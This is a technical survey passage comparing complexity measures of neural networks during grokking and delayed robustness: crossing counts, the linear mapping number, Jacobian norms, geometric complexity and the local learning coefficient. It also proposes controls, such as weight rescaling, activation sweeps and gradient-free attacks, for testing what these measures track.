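| All tokens, in a random direction of total length 0.005 | about 0.0003 | about 0.00002 |
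| All tokens, in the same direction, with total length 0.005 | about 0.0003 | about 0.0003 |

A random direction barely moves the average because the changes to different tokens mostly cancel. An attacker can choose changes that add up, as in the last row. A crossing count along 25 random directions would almost never include such a coordinated change, but a gradient-based attack on the whole sequence would search for one.

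A neuron can also be counted in more than one way. A transformer applies the same MLP at every position, so one neuron has 256 pre-activations in a sequence of 256 tokens. Counting each pre-activation separately gives longer sequences higher totals. Counting the neuron once if its pre-activation changes sign at any position treats a change at one position the same as a change at all 256. Crossing counts from transformers are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention and sequence length.

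### Changes in attention that the count leaves out

Humayun and colleagues also interpret local complexity as the density of different circuits, meaning the parts of a network that compute its output for a given input. In a ReLU network, crossing a region border adds one neuron to the circuit or removes one. In a transformer, the circuit also depends on which tokens attend to which. As Golden notes, Elhage and colleagues had earlier found interpretable circuits in networks made only of attention layers. Such a network has no MLP neurons, so its crossing count would be zero however many circuits it had.

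The count can also miss a change in attention that resembles region migration. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by δ. The weight on the higher-scoring token is s(δ/τ), and the following table shows how fast this weight changes with δ.

| Temperature | At a tie (δ = 0) | With a lead of 1 (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.197 |
| τ = 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.00045 |

Lowering the temperature to a tenth makes attention ten times as sensitive at the tie and less than 1/400 as sensitive where one token leads by 1. Larger queries or keys, learned during training, can have the same effect. If one token scores clearly highest at most data points, the attention weights then become nearly constant around the data and change steeply near the ties. The model could become more robust in this way even if no MLP neuron's zero moved away from the data.

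## Which complexity measures need no linear regions?

The crossing count misses the curvature of attention and of smooth activations. Other measures use the network's outputs or its training loss, so they apply to any architecture. The linear mapping number (LMN) is the closest of these to a count of linear regions.

### The linear mapping number

Along a line that stays inside one linear region, the output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, turn this into a test that works with any activation: how close to constant is the rate at which the output changes between two data points? For N data points, they compute LMN as follows:

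1. Run the network at 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between two data points, i and j.
2. For each output coordinate, compute r², the squared correlation between the output and the position on the line.
3. Average r² over the output coordinates to get L_ij, the linear connectivity of the pair.
4. Do this for every pair, and put the results in an N × N matrix L with ones on the diagonal.
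5. Find the eigenvalues of L, take their absolute values and divide by the total, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities p₁, …, p_N.
6. Compute the entropy S = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. Then LMN = 2^S.

For example, suppose six data points form three clusters of two, with the output perfectly linear within each cluster and r² zero between clusters. L then consists of three 2 × 2 blocks of ones, with eigenvalues 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum gives three probabilities of 1/3, so S = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 and LMN = 3. More generally, c equal clusters give an LMN of c. A linear network always has an LMN of 1, and the largest possible value is N.

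LMN is not always a whole number. A single ReLU neuron has a kink at 0, but a straight line fitted to its output between −1 and 1 still has an r² of 0.8. If −1 and 1 are the only two data points, LMN is 1.38, although they lie in different linear regions. For a symmetric parabola, such as x² between −1 and 1, r² is 0 because the output falls as much as it rises and the best-fitting line is flat.

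LMN can also count one linear map as two. The inputs −0.5 and 2.5 lie on the flat ends of the tent function, where the network computes the same constant, 0. The tent between them is symmetric, so r² is zero and LMN is 2. LMN would still be 2 if the tent were a hundredth of its height, because rescaling the output doesn't change r².

With 1,000 data points, the method requires about 10.5 million runs of the network to cover all 499,500 pairs, compared with 50,000 runs for the crossing count at its usual settings.

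### LMN during grokking

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks with SiLU activations on three tasks:

- addition modulo 31;
- composition of permutations of four objects (the group S4, which has 24 elements);
- bitwise XOR of two five-digit binary numbers, where each digit of the answer is 1 if the two input digits differ.

They trained each network on 80% of the possible inputs for 20,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.2. In all three tasks, LMN fell steadily between the step where training accuracy reached 100% and the step where test accuracy did. During this phase, LMN was nearly linear in the test loss, while the overall size of the weights had a more complicated, curved relation to the test loss. They judge this from plots and give no correlation coefficient.

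For modular addition, they also compared the matrix L at three steps. Outputs were more linear between data points at step 7,600, after the network had generalised, than at step 200, just after it had memorised the training set. They were also fairly linear before training, because an untrained network is close to linear. LMN therefore starts low, rises during memorisation and falls late in training, whereas the crossing count usually falls at first.

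On XOR, LMN rose again after the network had generalised, then fell a second time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two ways of handling each digit. It could use four maps, one for each of the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), or three maps, by treating (0,1) and (1,0) alike. Their evidence is that LMN changed direction at about 15 and 20, which match three and four maps for each of the five digits. But it is unclear why the number of maps should be added across digits. If a network chose among three maps for each digit independently, it could combine them in 3⁵ = 243 ways. Liu and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

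### The choice of layer and path

These results describe the part of the network from the first hidden layer to the outputs. For modular addition, Liu and colleagues also computed LMN from the embeddings and from the second hidden layer. Both measures levelled off soon after memorisation, so only LMN from the first hidden layer showed progress during the delay. They argue that the network has not yet processed the embeddings, and that the second hidden layer is too close to the outputs for its LMN to differ from the training curve.

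The result for the embeddings weakens the claim that the whole network becomes simpler. LMN from the embeddings to the outputs showed no such progress, and it is the version most like a region count because linear regions are parts of the input space.

At the first hidden layer, training also moves the data points, because each point is a set of activations. Suppose a SiLU neuron in the next layer receives −1 for one example and 1 for another. If training changes these values to 5 and 7, the neuron becomes almost linear between them without any change to its weights. LMN can fall because the first layer has moved the examples, even if the rest of the network still computes the same function. In a deeper network, someone would also have to choose which layer to measure before knowing which one would give a warning, and the three-layer results don't show how to choose.

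In modular arithmetic, the straight path between two examples, like the crossing count's neighbourhoods, can include points that correspond to no input. For example, the midpoint between the activations for 3 + 5 and 10 + 20 generally corresponds to no pair of numbers. The close relation between LMN and test loss therefore need not be causal. LMN is more vulnerable to this problem than the crossing count because it depends on the whole distance between examples.

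As a result, LMN and the crossing count can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network's output is 0 up to x = c, rises at a constant rate to 1 at x = 1 − c, then stays at 1. The data points are 0 and 1, and the crossing count uses r = 0.005.

| Positions of the kinks | Crossing count at each data point | r² between the points | LMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.996 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
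| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

From top to bottom, the kinks move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary at 0.5, as in region migration. The crossing count falls, but LMN rises. The late fall in LMN is therefore not evidence of region migration, and LMN might rise in a classifier that undergoes region migration.

### Measures of slope

A simpler measure is how strongly the output responds to the input at each data point. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measures this for a classifier's probabilities. The input Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every input coordinate. The paper averages the Jacobian's Frobenius norm ‖J(x)‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, over test points. Adding Gaussian noise of small variance s to every input coordinate changes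 the probabilities by an expected squared distance of about s‖J(x)‖².

One study compared the Jacobian norm with a count of neuron switches along a closed path through shifted copies of an image, using thousands of fully connected image classifiers, nearly all of which had fitted their whole training set. One experiment paired networks that differed in a single respect, such as whether they were trained on true or random labels. The network that generalised better had the lower Jacobian norm and almost always the lower switch count; the only exceptions came from comparing training on small batches with training on the full dataset. Across networks of different sizes, the Jacobian norm still correlated with the gap between training and test performance, but the switch count did not, because it depends heavily on the number of neurons.

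Two observations by Novak and colleagues anticipate later work on local complexity. They found that, on a plane through three training images, the last hidden layer's region borders were sparser around the images after training. Humayun and colleagues described region migration six years later. Novak and colleagues also counted sign changes in tanh networks and found this measure qualitatively similar to the count for piecewise-linear activations. They give no numbers for this comparison, which covers trained networks and not the timing of changes during training.

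The Jacobian norm can fall merely because a classifier becomes more confident. Suppose a classifier has two classes and, at some image, the correct class's score leads by 2 and this lead has a slope of 1, which gives a Jacobian norm of 0.15. If training multiplies the scores by 10, the lead becomes 20 and its slope 10. The norm drops to about 0.00000003 because the probability of the correct class is now almost 1, even though the decision boundary has not moved. A classifier can also be confident when it is wrong. Novak and colleagues found some misclassified test points whose Jacobian norms were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified points.

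Geometric complexity avoids this saturation by using the scores, or logits, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define it as the average squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian over the training set D:

GC = (1/|D|) Σ ‖∇f(x)‖².

For a linear map with slope A, geometric complexity (GC) is ‖A‖². For a ReLU network, each region contributes its ‖A‖², weighted by its share of the training points. If three training points lie at x = −1 and one at x = 0.5, the tent network's slopes at those points are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so GC = 1/4. Geometric complexity resembles Patel and Montúfar's total variation, but it squares the slopes and adds no noise to the biases.

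Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell when they strengthened penalties on the size of the weights, on the largest amplification in each layer, or on the steepness of the loss. It also fell as they increased the proportion of noisy training labels, whereas Novak and colleagues found higher Jacobian norms in networks trained on random labels. These results need not conflict, because Novak and colleagues compared networks that had fitted every random label, while Dherin and colleagues studied label noise as a form of regularisation, which can keep a network from fitting its data closely. Novak and colleagues also report that the Jacobian of the logits, which avoids saturation, predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities.

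Both slope measures respond to bends in the function only through their effect on the slopes at the data points. A steep linear classifier scores high on geometric complexity although it has no bends. Novak and colleagues also define a measure of bending, the total change in a network's slope along a path. In a ReLU network, it depends on the size of each kink, while the switch count gives every kink equal weight. In a smooth network, it includes gradual bends, and it would also detect curvature due to attention. Novak and colleagues used the switch count partly because the bending measure takes much more computation on a densely sampled path. But the bending measure would be a better basis for a version of local complexity that applies to all architectures.

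### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a property of the space of weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can produce the same function. As Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain, the definition starts from a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks,

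V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number and λ is the LLC.

| Loss near the minimum | Settings with loss at most ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of area πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ having no effect | Strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters has an LLC of d/2. The LLC is lower when the loss is very flat in some directions, so a low LLC means that many nearby parameter settings fit almost equally well.

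In the theory, a Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of n × loss + λ log n, where λ is the LLC. If two solutions fit equally well, it therefore prefers the one with the smaller LLC. But grokking occurs on a fixed training set, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not determine when gradient descent will move from one solution to another.

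LLC does not depend on what the network computes between the training examples. In modular addition, for example, a weight change that affects outputs only for inputs between valid pairs leaves the loss the same, so it counts as a free direction. LLC therefore avoids the main objection to LMN, but for the same reason it does not measure robustness to small changes in the input. Researchers can also estimate LLC for part of a network, such as a single attention head, by varying only that part's weights.

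For most networks, researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the trained ones with a noisy form of gradient descent. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this method on polynomial regression and got estimates below the theoretical value, which is about half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials can become equivalent when the inputs lie in a short interval, but two different polynomials cannot agree throughout an interval. The finite sample of 500 points could explain part of the shortfall. The sampler may also fail to distinguish nearly flat directions from exactly flat ones.

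Cullen and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) during grokking in two-layer networks with the activation x², trained on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC peaked after the networks had memorised the training set, then fell as validation accuracy increased. They estimated the LLC from training data alone, so it could in principle give a warning without a test set.

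The evidence for this fall is the measured curve, because Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not predict it by themselves. For 1,024 neurons, the formulas give an LLC of at most 27,136 for memorisation and 80,896 for a typical generalising solution, which would be an increase. The two values count different sets of weights, since the memorisation formula treats the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues note that redundant neurons would lower the generalising value, but the network would have to rely on fewer than about 344 distinct neurons to bring it below 27,136.

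LLC is also a poor way to compare different networks. In the same study, the final LLC grew in proportion to network width, although networks of every width generalised. Lakkapragada briefly mentions a regression problem where a wide ReLU network meant to represent memorisation had a lower LLC than a linear model meant to represent generalisation.

### How rescaling affects each measure

The following table shows how four changes to a ReLU network affect each measure, assuming that LMN uses the path from the inputs to the logits.

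| Change | LMN | Jacobian norm | Geometric complexity | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, divide its outgoing weights by 10 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all inputs by 10, divide the first-layer weights by 10 | Same | Divided by 10 | Divided by 100 | Same |
| Multiply the last layer's weights and biases by 10 | Same | Falls at confident points, can rise near the boundary | Multiplied by 100 | Can change |
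| Add the same constant to every logit | Same | Same | Same | Same |

All four measures pass the first test, which the border density fails at a fixed noise level. The exact LLC is invariant, but its estimate can still change because the sampler takes steps of a chosen size in weight space.

Ordinary measures of flatness can differ between weight settings that compute the same function. For example, if a network computes w₁w₂x and its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², the settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the function x. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all the weights, is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1/2 at both.

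The third row matters most late in training, when larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy loss. Logit growth alone can then lower the Jacobian norm and raise geometric complexity in the same run. LMN would not change, so it would not show whether the network had become steeper.

### Do the measures change at the same time?

No published experiment appears to have tracked local complexity alongside LMN, the Jacobian norm, geometric complexity or LLC in the same grokking runs. *Two Speeds of Learning* lists the crossing count with two other general progress measures: weight sparsity, and O-information, which describes statistical dependence among groups of neurons. It criticises all three for lacking a theory of why generalisation is delayed.

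The clearest comparison of timing for one of these measures comes from Cullen and colleagues, who estimated LLC and the trace of the Hessian in the same 100 runs. During grokking, both measures peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. After accuracy levelled off, LLC kept falling towards a plateau, but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network kept losing complexity while the loss became steeper in the remaining directions.

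*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* combines more kinds of evidence from a 48-layer transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97. As the network grokked, the attention heads with the most causal influence on its answers became concentrated in the early and late layers, the embeddings concentrated on a few wave frequencies, and the block-decomposition estimate of the weights' complexity dropped. However, the main analysis uses only steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, so if one measure changed at step 2,000 and another at step 9,000, they would appear to change together.

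The paper also reports that the block-decomposition estimate, spectral entropy and effective rank all collapsed at the grokking point. Their agreement gives less support than three independent measures would, because all three describe regularities in a network's weight matrices and are likely to move together. The singular-learning part uses half the number of non-zero weights in a separate, simplified model instead of measuring the transformer's LLC. That model's training rule sets small weights to zero, so a fall is built in. The paper's "geometric complexity" increases as a distribution becomes more concentrated, and is unrelated to the measure of the same name by Dherin and colleagues.

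When effective rank falls relative to grokking is disputed. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* computes effective rank from the embedding matrix by squaring the singular values, normalising them to sum to 1 and taking the exponential of their entropy, much as LMN does with eigenvalues. In GELU MLPs learning arithmetic modulo 59, the rank came close to its final value a median of 17,000 steps after grokking for multiplication and 18,000 for addition. At grokking, it was still three to five times its final value in most settings.

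Part of the disagreement is about which point in the compression to time. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* uses the step at which 90% of the fall in rank after grokking is complete, rather than the step at which the fall begins. The delay is 0.65 times the number of steps it took to grok with a threshold of 80%, and 1.46 times with a threshold of 95%. The rank can also seem to settle before it reaches its final value. In some runs with little weight decay, it held steady at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later.

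| Measure | Network | Timing relative to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| LMN | SiLU MLP | Falls between memorisation and generalisation |
| LLC | Two-layer network with x² | Peaks before, falls during and after |
| Trace of the Hessian | Two-layer network with x² | Peaks before, falls during, rises after |
| Effective rank of embeddings | GELU MLP | Nears its final value at least 10,000 steps after |

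*At-Grok Is Not Converged* also cites work by Sivasankar on modular addition, where a measure of how well a network's wave-like components synchronise reached its later level about 1,700 steps before grokking. These timings cannot be combined into one timeline, because the experiments used different networks and different definitions of when a change occurs.

Whether a measure peaks before grokking can also depend on the task. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks how much of the variation in the weights during training lies along a single direction. This share peaked before grokking on modular arithmetic and on Dyck, a bracket-matching task. On SCAN, which requires translating commands into sequences of actions, it was still increasing when the network grokked, so waiting for the peak would have given no warning.

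Spectral entropy and the size of the weights usually fall together, but an experiment can change one without the other. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an experiment that mixed a network's representations during training to keep their spectral entropy from falling. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average, and 8,304 steps later when the experiment also rescaled the weights to match their usual size, so the size of the weights cannot explain the delay. The paper concludes that the fall in entropy is the main cause of generalisation, but mixing the representations may also have slowed learning in other ways.

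## Which controls would show whether these measures track a shared training phase?

At least three hypotheses could explain why local complexity falls late in training, around the time a network becomes robust or starts to generalise. The shared-phase hypothesis is that many kinds of networks become simpler around the data late in training, and that the crossing count detects this even when the activation is smooth. The ReLU-geometry hypothesis is that training rearranges region borders in this way only in piecewise-linear networks, so a falling count in a GELU network must have another cause. The common-cause hypothesis is that another quantity changes late in training and affects the count and the accuracy separately. This quantity could be the weight norm, the gradient norm, or the logit scale (the typical size of the logits).

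The weight norm could also affect robustness through the borders. If shrinking weights moved the borders away from the data, and this made the network robust, the count would measure a link in the causal chain. Under the common-cause hypothesis, moving the borders while holding the weight norm and the other candidates fixed would not change robustness. Patel and Montúfar's theory gives this hypothesis some support, since small enough weights force the border density to be low, whatever else happens in training.

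### How researchers tested the weight norm

Researchers have already run most of the tests that local complexity needs on the weight norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark explained grokking by the overall size of the weights, and ordinary training runs seem to support them. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, networks learning addition modulo 59 grokked at an average norm between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the possible sums. This looks like a threshold that the norm has to reach before a network can generalise.

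Some networks grok without a falling norm, which rules out a general threshold of this kind. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes a two-layer MLP that grokked on modular arithmetic without weight decay while its norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for addition and subtraction, and according to *Two Speeds of Learning*, Golechha saw similar behaviour on MNIST with a modified loss.

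Other experiments compared networks with equal initial norms. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) took a sparse subnetwork from a network that had already generalised and retrained it from its initial weights. The subnetwork generalised much faster than dense networks with the same initial norm. However, this comparison matched the norms only at the start, and training can soon cancel a difference in initial norm.

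*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) matched the norm throughout training. The researchers added a loss that built the task's true structure into the network's representations. Some runs then generalised sooner, and the norm rose from about 50 to between 105 and 150. They then trained networks without the added loss, using the same initial weights and data, and forced the norm to match the earlier runs at every epoch. None of these 15 runs generalised, so the norm's path cannot explain the speed-up.

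To find out what the norm does control, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value. The networks grokked at every value tested, but at very different times.

| Norm, relative to the norm at which an ordinary run grokked | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

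A high norm only delays grokking, but at the highest norm no run grokked within 20,000 steps. The researchers had earlier stopped training at that point and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

Larger weights also produce larger logits, so this experiment changed both at once. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the two by dividing the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. The table gives medians over 12 seeds for addition modulo 59.

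| Relative norm | Temperature | Logit scale at grokking | Steps to memorise | Steps to grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 23.9 | 175 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 34.3 | 175 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 175 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 175 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 200 | 3,450 |

Bringing the logit scale back to 23.9 removes 83% of the extra delay, although the norm is still 15% higher. For addition modulo 97, it removes 89%. The temperature hardly affects the time to memorise, so it doesn't simply speed up training. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the targets fix the size of the outputs, and the temperature hardly changes the logit scale. Raising the norm still delays grokking in that case, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and Truong does not determine why.

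The logit scale in the table is partly a result of grokking, because Truong measured it at the moment the network grokked. The causal evidence comes from changing the temperature in small networks on one kind of task. But the experiment shows how a measure can closely predict grokking in ordinary runs even when most of its apparent effect comes from something else. For local complexity, the evidence so far comes mostly from ordinary runs and from changes to width, data or weight decay, each of which alters many things besides the borders.

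### Checks on the measure

Four checks can show whether a falling count reflects a change in the function near the data. The hypotheses predict different results.

| Check | Shared phase | ReLU geometry | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale neurons without changing the function | The late fall remains | The late fall remains | The fall in border density shrinks, if the scale of the weights caused it |
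| Count crossings of a threshold other than zero | A ReLU network shows the fall only near zero, a GELU network throughout its bend | A ReLU network shows the fall only near zero, a GELU network shows no fixed pattern | The count falls at every threshold |
| Scale the radius with the activations | The late fall remains | The late fall remains in ReLU networks | The fall shrinks, if growing activations caused it |
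| Change the activation gradually from GELU to ReLU | Bending near the data falls late at every sharpness | Bending falls late only when the activation is sharp | The timing follows the norm or logit scale at every sharpness |

The rescaling check divides each ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number. Recomputing the border density after this rescaling at every checkpoint would show how much of its late fall came from the scale of the weights. Results for both measures from the same runs are missing.

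Counting crossings at another threshold is a placebo test, because a ReLU neuron doesn't bend where its pre-activation passes through, say, 1. The threshold should be a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of each neuron's pre-activation over the data, so that it grows with the pre-activations. Suppose the pre-activations start out normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the radius is small, and the gradients stay the same length. The following table compares two ways training could lower the count at zero.

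| Change in the pre-activations | Crossings of zero | Crossings of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All become three times as large | −67% | −67% |
| They split into two clusters at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 | −99% | +172% |

In the first row, the data are further from every threshold, not only from zero. A growing activation could have this effect. In the second row, the data have moved away from the kink specifically, as region migration implies. The published curves count crossings only at zero, so they are compatible with both.

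The GPT model of Humayun and colleagues needs the radius check because its embeddings may have grown during training. The MNIST and CIFAR10 results use neighbourhoods of fixed images, so the check is unnecessary for them.

It would also help to record each neuron's distance to its border, approximately |z|/‖∇z‖, instead of counting the borders within a single radius. Hanin and Rolnick found that the amount of border and the distance to the nearest border stayed roughly constant while networks trained on MNIST. This may not contradict the later results, because their runs made only twenty passes through the data, and the late fall on MNIST began after about 2,000. The nearest border can also stay in place while most others move away. If one border is 0.001 away from an image and ten others move from 0.004 to 0.01, the nearest distance doesn't change, but the count within a radius of 0.005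 drops from 11 to 1.

### From GELU to ReLU by degrees

Switching from GELU to ReLU changes the activation in one step. The activation GELU(αz)/α approaches ReLU as α grows, so varying α allows smaller steps with the same task and architecture.

The crossing count needs to be paired with a measure of bending that works for any α. One option is to compare the slope of each neuron's activation function at two opposite corners of the neighbourhood and add up the differences over all neurons. For ReLU, the difference is 1 if the neuron switches between the two corners and 0 otherwise. For a smooth activation, it is the amount the neuron bends between them. The table gives this measure for two neurons with weight vectors of length 1, one with a pre-activation of 0 at the data point and the other with a pre-activation of 0.1. The corners are 0.005 from the data point on either side, at right angles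 to each neuron's zero surface.

| α | Bend of the neuron at zero | Bend of the neuron at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0 |

The crossing count is 1 for the neuron at zero and 0 for the other in every row. This reflects a real difference in bending at α = 100 but almost none at α = 1. If the count falls late at every α but the bend measure falls only when α is large, the count is misleading in smooth networks, as the ReLU-geometry hypothesis implies.

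Training can reduce the differences in sharpness created by the α sweep, because a GELU network whose weights grow can come to bend as sharply as a network with a larger α. Researchers therefore have to measure the bending at each checkpoint rather than infer it from α.

Weight decay also has to be chosen carefully, because with the same value for every α, some networks might not even memorise the training data, as happened to some of Manir and Rupa's GELU networks.

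### Comparison runs

A useful measure should behave differently in networks that generalise late, immediately or never. Models with a single linear region are the simplest comparison, since they can generalise late while their local complexity stays at zero. One could extend this comparison to deep networks by training a linear network and a ReLU network on the same task, such as Patel and Montúfar's regression on Gaussian data. If the test error fell equally late in both, the fall in the ReLU network's local complexity would not be needed to explain the delay. If the ReLU network generalised later, and only after its local complexity fell, the borders between its linear regions might be responsible for the difference.

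The random-label runs are the opposite case, because the late fall occurs even though there is nothing to generalise. They count against the shared-phase hypothesis if the phase is supposed to be generalisation, but not if it is the simplification of a network that has finished memorising. In the latter case, robustness should still rise after the fall in every random-label run, and checking this would require the timing for each run.

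Manir and Rupa's weight decay experiments offer a better negative control, because the task has a rule that some networks never learn. They trained four-layer GELU networks on addition modulo 97, with three seeds per setting and at most 400,000 steps.

| Weight decay | Memorised the training set | Grokked | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Yes | 0 of 3 | |
| 0.00005 | Yes | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
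| 0.0001 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | No | 0 of 3 | |

Manir and Rupa did not measure local complexity. If the count fell after the same number of steps in the first four rows, it would track the length of training or the end of memorisation. Under the shared-phase hypothesis, the count should fall earlier where grokking comes earlier, and should not fall in the first row. The common-cause hypothesis makes a similar prediction because weight decay also changes the norm. This comparison therefore cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

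A network that has not grokked by the end of a run may still do so later, as the 20,000-step limit in the weight-norm experiments showed. The analysis should therefore treat such a run as right-censored, recording only that the network had not grokked by the last step.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* provides a suitable way to test networks that generalise at once. It varies a "laziness" parameter, which determines how far a network can fit the data without changing its features much. Changing this parameter can make grokking more dramatic or eliminate it. If the count still fell late in networks that generalised early, the fall could not be a sign that generalisation is about to begin. The closest existing evidence is that the ascent disappears in MNIST runs with more correctly labelled images, but those runs also changed the data.

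*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) introduces another measure, which changes together with the test loss during grokking. But when tested in transformers with more layers, it kept decreasing while test accuracy fluctuated violently, so a steady decline in the measure does not guarantee that accuracy has stabilized.

### Attacks that do not rely on gradients

Researchers need to establish how much of the delayed robustness is real before asking what causes it. Some of it may be gradient masking, in which a network seems robust only because its gradients mislead attacks such as PGD.

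Since PGD takes steps of a fixed size, a uniformly smaller gradient weakens the attack only through rounding. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 5 higher than the other class on some image. The attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which combines the gradients of the two scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a positive constant changes no decision, but it has the following effect in 32-bit arithmetic.

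| Last layer multiplied by | Lead | Weight on the wrong class's score | Weight on the correct class's score | Effect on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | Follows the difference between the scores |
| 10 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0 | Ignores the correct class's score |
| 40 | 200 | 0 | 0 | Does not move |

One check that takes little compute is to divide the last layer's weights and biases by a suitable constant at each checkpoint and run PGD again. If accuracy under attack drops, the growth of the logits had kept PGD from finding some adversarial examples. This rescaling cannot change the crossing count, because the last layer has no activation function.

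Gradients can also mislead without any rounding. In a large flat region around an image, the slope says little about the function beyond the nearest border, so region migration itself could make PGD weaker. The following tests address this problem:

- Report the gradient-free part of AutoAttack separately. Humayun and colleagues give only the combined result, which also rose late in training.
- Attack late checkpoints with adversarial examples made for earlier ones. If these succeed where the network's own gradients lead nowhere, the gradients are hiding weaknesses.
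- Run PGD with ε = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1. This allows the attacker to turn every image the same shade of grey, so accuracy above chance proves that the attack is failing.
- In small MNIST networks, use mixed-integer programming to determine whether any permitted alteration changes the answer.

If delayed robustness disappeared in these tests, logit growth or flat regions would account for the PGD curves, and there would be no late change in robustness for the borders to explain. If it remained, all three hypotheses would still be possible.

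### Pushing the borders away on purpose

The most direct test of whether the borders matter is to move them and see whether robustness changes. *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* lists among its contributions that region migration "can be regularized", but its experiments vary only batch normalisation and weight decay, and do not measure accuracy on adversarial examples. Both interventions also change the scale of the weights or the course of training, so they do not isolate the effect of the borders.

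A direct method would add a penalty to the training loss for every border close to a training point. If d is the approximate distance from the training point to a neuron's border, the penalty could be max(0, 1 − d/r). This is zero for borders further away than r, and 0.6 for a border 0.002 away when r = 0.005. The method of Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein also rewards distance from the decision boundary. This method must leave that reward out, because it would make the networks more robust even if the borders did not matter.

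The experiment needs four groups of networks with the same initial weights and data:

| Group | If the borders affect robustness | Under the common-cause hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Robustness rises late | Robustness rises late |
| Penalty on borders near the data | Robustness rises sooner | No change in timing |
| Reward that keeps the borders near the data | Robustness rises later or not at all | No change in timing |
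| Same penalty, but on crossings of one standard deviation | No change in timing | No change in timing |

The last group is a placebo that receives an extra loss of the same form, aimed at surfaces where a ReLU neuron does not bend. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* shows why such a group is useful, because the speed-up it found from an added loss depended on the content of that loss. The fastest run used the task's true structure and generalised in 2,000 epochs, 2.75 times as fast as the same seed without the added loss. When the structure was shuffled, no network generalised within the budget. Networks given a coherent but wrong structure generalised almost as reliably as those given the true one, but no faster than networks without the added loss.

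The penalty has to act throughout training. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaling the weights once, to relative norms from 0.70 to 1.30, left the time to grok within about 15% of the control, but holding the norm between 0.90 and 1.15 changed it by a factor of 7.3. A single shift of the borders might also wear off, in which case a null result would be weak evidence.

A network could also satisfy the penalty by keeping most neurons permanently on or off around the data and still be steep there, so the slope and margin at each image need to be measured too. If robustness rose only in networks whose slope fell relative to the margin, the slope would be the better explanation.

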